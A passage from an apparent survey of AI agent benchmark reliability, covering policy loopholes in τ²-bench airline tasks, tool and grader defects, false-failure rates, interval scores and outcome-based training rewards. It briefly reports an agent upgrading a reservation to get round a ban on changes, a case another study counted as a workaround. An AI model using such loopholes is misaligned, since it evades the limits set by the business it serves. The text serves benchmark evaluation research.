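In *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, Cao (2026) searched the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench for points where a competent agent could justify more than one action. The audit first checks, without looking at any runs, whether each policy clause covers the situation, settles the edge cases, combines clearly with other clauses and avoids unstated assumptions. It then examines tasks that agents failed. A task counts as affected if the agent relied on a particular clause, the clause is ambiguous or incomplete, and a competent person could defend the agent's decision.

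Cao excludes tasks whose expected answer breaks the policy under every reading. Those are annotation errors, and correcting the answer fixes them. Fixing a loophole requires a clearer policy or a grader that accepts several answers.

The audit found 15 loopholes in the airline policy and two in the retail policy. Five of the airline loopholes affected seven of the 50 tasks. GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral Large 3 each attempted every task four times.

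| Task | Request | What the policy leaves open | Expected answer | Runs passed (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Complaint about a delayed flight | Whether the agent must change or cancel the booking before it compensates the customer | Send $50 | 1 |
| 27 | The same, for three passengers | The same | Send $150 | 0 |
| 5 | The same, from a business-class passenger who doesn't clearly ask for a change | Whether the agent should offer compensation | Offer none | 9 |
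| 13 | New destination on a basic economy ticket | Whether cancelling and rebooking is a permitted way round the ban on changes | Hand over to a human | 9 |
| 29 | Flights to a different New York airport | The same | Change the existing booking | 5 |
| 32 | A different flight on a basic economy ticket | Whether a cabin upgrade lifts the ban on changing flights | Upgrade, then change | 1 |
| 45 | A refund or a new date on a basic economy ticket | The same | Refuse | 6 |

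The compensation clause lets the agent offer a certificate "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". This could mean that the agent must change or cancel the reservation first, or it could just describe the usual situation. In one run of task 27, GPT-5 followed the first, stricter reading, changed the customer's flights and then sent the expected $150. The run failed because the reference solution contains no flight change.

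Task 29 may not belong on the list. The policy forbids changing a booking's destination, but the expected answer changes it from LaGuardia to JFK. Unless "destination" means the city and not the airport, this looks like an annotation error.

Agents passed 37% of runs on the seven tasks and 51% on the other 43. The gap was 32 percentage points for GPT-5 and about five for each of the other models. Cao argues that if these tasks were simply harder, the strongest model should have had the smallest gap.

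These averages are weaker evidence than the individual cases. A task could be listed only if at least one run had failed, which lowers the group's average whatever the cause. Seven of Kimi's eight runs on tasks 2 and 27 ended early because of tool errors or missing data, so those zeros don't reflect the policy. Also, only one person made the final judgements about which decisions were defensible.

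No retail task was affected, because the tools resolve the policy's ambiguities. For example, the retail policy doesn't specify whether a customer can cancel an order after modifying it, but modifying an order changes its status, and the tool then rejects a cancellation. The airline policy warns that "the API does not check" whether a booking qualifies for cancellation, so the agent has to enforce that rule itself, as in the running example.

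Ambiguity also affects rules about the process. In a case described earlier, He and colleagues counted it as a workaround when an agent upgraded a reservation to business class and then cancelled it. Cao's catalogue lists as an open question whether a "business flight" is one that the customer booked in business class or one that is in business class now. A rule that fails the run is based on the first meaning.

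### New tasks under the old policy

In March 2026 a revised version, τ³-bench, replaced many of these tasks. Sierra, the company behind Barres and colleagues' benchmark, credits many of the corrections to users and outside audits, especially one by Amazon. Cao compared the files and found that the revision changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven on the list. The text of the airline and retail policies stayed the same.

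Most of the seven corrections change what the simulated customer wants. In tasks 2, 5 and 27, the customer now refuses to change or cancel anything, and the agent should offer no compensation. In task 13, the customer refuses a new booking. The corrections make these tasks fairer, but the clause is still unclear for anyone who writes a new task about a delayed flight.

Cao's most striking example is a pair of revised tasks about cabin upgrades. In task 32, the customer asks for an upgrade followed by a flight change, and the agent should carry out both. In task 45, the customer refuses any upgrade, and the agent should change nothing. Cao describes these as opposite answers under the same clause.

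The revised tasks contradict each other less than that suggests. In the revised task 45, the customer refuses an upgrade, so the answer doesn't depend on whether an upgrade would have lifted the ban. Both answers also follow from a sentence Cao proposes adding to the policy, which bars the agent from suggesting an upgrade as a way around a restriction unless the customer explicitly requests it. The original tasks conflicted more directly. The reference solution for task 32 used the upgrade, while GPT-5 and Kimi each failed a run of task 45 after trying the same thing. The revision removed that conflict but did not resolve how to read the policy clause.

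Other reviewers don't always agree about which tasks are ambiguous. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for τ-bench keeps only 26 of the original 50 airline tasks. It drops some because their answers issue certificates when the required preconditions aren't met, which treats the strict reading of the compensation clause as clearly correct. The τ³-bench revision labelled the answers to tasks 2 and 27 "Incorrect Action". Cao replies that a trained annotator would not have misread a clear clause, but trained annotators also make ordinary mistakes.

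The revised tasks may still need work. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen (2026) had two language models rate, from 1 to 10, how well the expected behaviour in each τ³-bench airline task fitted the policy. Their average ratings were 5.3 and 3.8. The scores were low partly because the benchmark usually specifies only the final outcome, while the models also checked for the steps that the policy requires.

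### Tools that don't match their documentation

The specification also includes the tools' documentation, which may not match their code. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, Bellibatlu and colleagues audited 34 tools from four benchmarks and confirmed seven defects.

The documentation for the τ²-bench tool that adds mobile data to a phone line requires the line to be active, but somebody had disabled the check in the code. In one test, the tool added 40 gigabytes to a suspended line and billed the customer $80.

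To see how this could affect grading, Bellibatlu and colleagues changed the reference solutions of 1,120 tasks to suspend the line, add the data and then reactivate the line. The grader passed all 1,120 runs with the defective tool and failed all of them after a repair, because the repaired tool correctly refused to add the data. These runs don't show how often the defect matters, because the researchers designed them to trigger the defect and none of the original reference solutions does so.

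The airline's cancellation tool also has a defect, because it never returns cancelled seats to the flight. Comparing databases can't reveal this, since the reference solution uses the same tool and so the gold state is missing the same seats.

In MedAgentBench, which tests agents on simulated medical records, the harness returns the message "executed successfully" for each write but doesn't change any record. The MedAgentBench paper describes this deliberate simplification, but the agent isn't told about it. The grader counts the success message as evidence of the write. A careful agent that read the record back would find no change and could reasonably conclude that its write had failed.

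### How many failures are wrong

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had graded as failures. Two language models labelled every run. Two groups of people then independently reviewed 104 of them, including every run on which the models' labels differed. Of the 150 verdicts, 23 (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 cases the agent had done the task correctly, and in seven the task was broken.

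| Benchmark | Failures examined | Correct runs rejected | Broken tasks | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 |

In a WebArena task, the agent correctly listed five book recommendations, but its answer didn't match the expected text. OSWorld graders rejected valid solutions that their designers hadn't foreseen. One OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine with no battery data. An AssistantBench task led the agent to a search engine that was down and then to a test meant to block bots.

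The overall rate is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 10.4% to 22.0%. On the 104 shared runs, individual reviewers' estimates of the share of wrong verdicts ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%. Dong and colleagues also sampled only failures, so their figures don't measure false passes. WorkArena had no wrong failure verdicts in their sample, but Abrich's edited runs showed that its grader can miss unrequested changes. Zhang and colleagues used language models to audit the graders of another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam. Of the 158 reported defects, 91 made a grader too lenient and 29 too strict.

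False fails matter more as agents improve. Suppose a benchmark's grader always rejects correct work on 4% of its tasks. Those tasks make up 10% of the failures for an agent that scores 60%, but 80% for an agent that scores 95%. A developer who studies the stronger agent's failures will therefore mostly be looking at problems with the grader.

### Reporting a range instead of one score

Sometimes nobody can check a verdict because the record of the run lacks the necessary evidence. Gao and Zhou (2026), in *Can Agent Benchmarks Support Their Scores?*, sort runs into those whose records support success, those whose records contradict it and those whose records can't settle the matter. If $P$ runs have support, $U$ are unknown and $N$ is the total, the score becomes the interval

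$$\left[\frac{P}{N},\; \frac{P+U}{N}\right].$$

Counting every unknown run as a failure gives the lower end of the interval, and counting every one as a success gives the upper end. For AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, the published percentages are consistent with 82 runs, of which 13 had support and 41 were unknown. The interval is therefore $13/82 = 15.9\%$ to $54/82 = 65.9\%$, while the benchmark's own score was 61.0%.

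| Benchmark | Original score | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 61.0% | 15.9–65.9% |
| AgentDojo | 80.7% | 63.7–80.3% |
| τ³-bench retail | 77.0% | 70.7–71.0% |
| AppWorld | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| MiniWoB | 40.0% | 39.3% |

For AndroidWorld, the main problem is missing evidence about the phone's final state. For the τ³-bench retail tasks, the evidence is nearly complete and contradicts some of the passes, so the original score lies six points above the interval. AppWorld's score stays the same, but it measures success only as the benchmark defines it, and a run can meet that definition even if the agent sends a payment request twice.

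*AgentEval* (2026) derives the same kind of interval and points out that it doesn't require the unknown runs to resemble the known ones. It does require every run to have a definite correct verdict. A task with an ambiguous policy has none, and better records wouldn't supply one. (The same was true of the patches that PatchDiff flagged when the issue didn't specify the right behaviour.)

The interval can still show how much the ambiguity matters. Cao's results cover 200 airline runs per model, including 28 on the seven affected tasks. Treating those 28 outcomes as unknown gives the following ranges.

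| Model | Original score | Range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60.0% | 55.5–69.5% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 47.5% | 41.5–55.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 40.0% | 35.0–49.0% |

GPT-5 ties with Kimi even in its worst case, so the seven tasks can't reverse their order, though they could reverse the order of Kimi and Mistral. The ranges are wider than they need to be, because some of the 28 runs failed by doing things that were wrong under any reading of the policy. In one, Mistral sent a $200 certificate after using the wrong rate and counting the passengers on the wrong reservation.

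### Should the route count?

Many correct runs are graded as failures because the grader checks the agent's steps when only the result matters. *TIER* (Kulkarni, Lu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument about training rewards. A reward based on resemblance to a reference trajectory penalises valid alternatives, and longer tasks have more of them. The references also need rewriting whenever the tools change.

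Their alternative never compares a run with a reference. Before scaling, a run can earn ten points:

- one if its tool calls are well formed
- up to three for valid tool names, parameters and data types
- one if every call executes successfully
- five if the final answer is correct.

Kulkarni and colleagues trained the same small model, Qwen3-8B, with different rewards and tested it on tasks that need up to six tool calls.

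| Reward | One call | Two calls | Four calls | Six calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format and final answer only | 94.4% | 1.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Resemblance to a reference | 90.0% | 14.7% | 24.4% | 0% |
| TIER without the execution point | 95.2% | 14.7% | 22.2% | 0% |
| Full TIER | 99.4% | 97.9% | 93.3% | 90.0% |

The paper attributes the reference-based reward's failure to its penalty for valid alternatives. The third row casts doubt on this explanation, because the reward there ignores the route and did about as badly. The experiment gives stronger support for checking that the calls work than for ignoring their order.

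The argument against references still holds for tasks like these, where any working route to the right answer is acceptable. But the reward does not depend on whether the agent had permission to act. The careless cancellation would receive the full reward because its only tool call is valid, executes successfully and produces the right result.

The argument for requiring particular steps is that people sometimes ask for more than a result. A customer who never agreed to a cancellation has a complaint even if the agent cancelled the right booking. Dong and colleagues recommend checking exactly what the task states, including the method if one is specified. *UniClawBench* (2026) instructs its judge to prioritize results over the exact path, unless a rule makes the path matter for safety or for identifying the right target.

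These positions conflict less than they seem to. Let $E$ be the set of runs with a correct result and $O$ the set of runs that meet every obligation about the process. The acceptable runs are $E \cap O$. A grader that ignores the process passes all of $E$, so it is wrong only about runs that reach the correct result but break an obligation. If a task has no such obligations, the grader makes no such mistakes, and making it require specific steps would only add false failures.

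Enforcing an obligation doesn't require a reference trajectory either. Kulkarni and colleagues could add the earlier rule about look-ups before cancellations as a fifth part of their reward and still give equal credit to every trajectory that follows it.

### Telling an obligation from a habit

A benchmark designer can test whether a step is an obligation by changing the run while keeping its end state fixed:

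1. *Delete the step.* Look for a rule, available to the agent, that the shorter run breaks, or a closely similar case in which leaving out the step would cause harm. If there is neither, the step is a habit and the grader should ignore it.
2. *Replace the step* with another that serves the same purpose. If this removes the objection, the obligation is to achieve that purpose, and the grader should accept either step.
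3. *Ask a second person* to repeat both checks using only the policy and the task. If the two people disagree, the policy needs a clearer sentence, or the grader needs to accept both answers.

The table applies the first two checks to steps a careful agent might take before cancelling the booking. It assumes that the airline, like τ-bench's shop, requires the customer's confirmation.

| Step | If the agent leaves it out | If the agent replaces it | What to require |
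|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the booking | It could cancel a month-old economy ticket | The customer's profile may show the same ticket class | Evidence from a reliable source that the ticket qualifies |
| Ask the customer to confirm | It could cancel a booking that the customer meant to keep | Different wording works equally well | Clear consent before the cancellation |
| Open the profile before the booking | Nothing goes wrong | No replacement needed | Nothing |
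| Look up the booking a second time | Nothing goes wrong unless the booking could have changed | No replacement needed | Nothing, unless the first result may be out of date |

The first row depends on why the airline wants the look-up. If the purpose is to establish that the ticket qualifies, the profile is enough. But if the airline also uses look-ups to record who opened which booking, reading the profile leaves that record incomplete, so the agent must make the tool call. The policy in the running example only tells the agent to look up the booking, so two careful people could disagree about whether the profile is enough. The airline would have to state its purpose in the policy before a grader could fairly fail an agent that relied on the profile.
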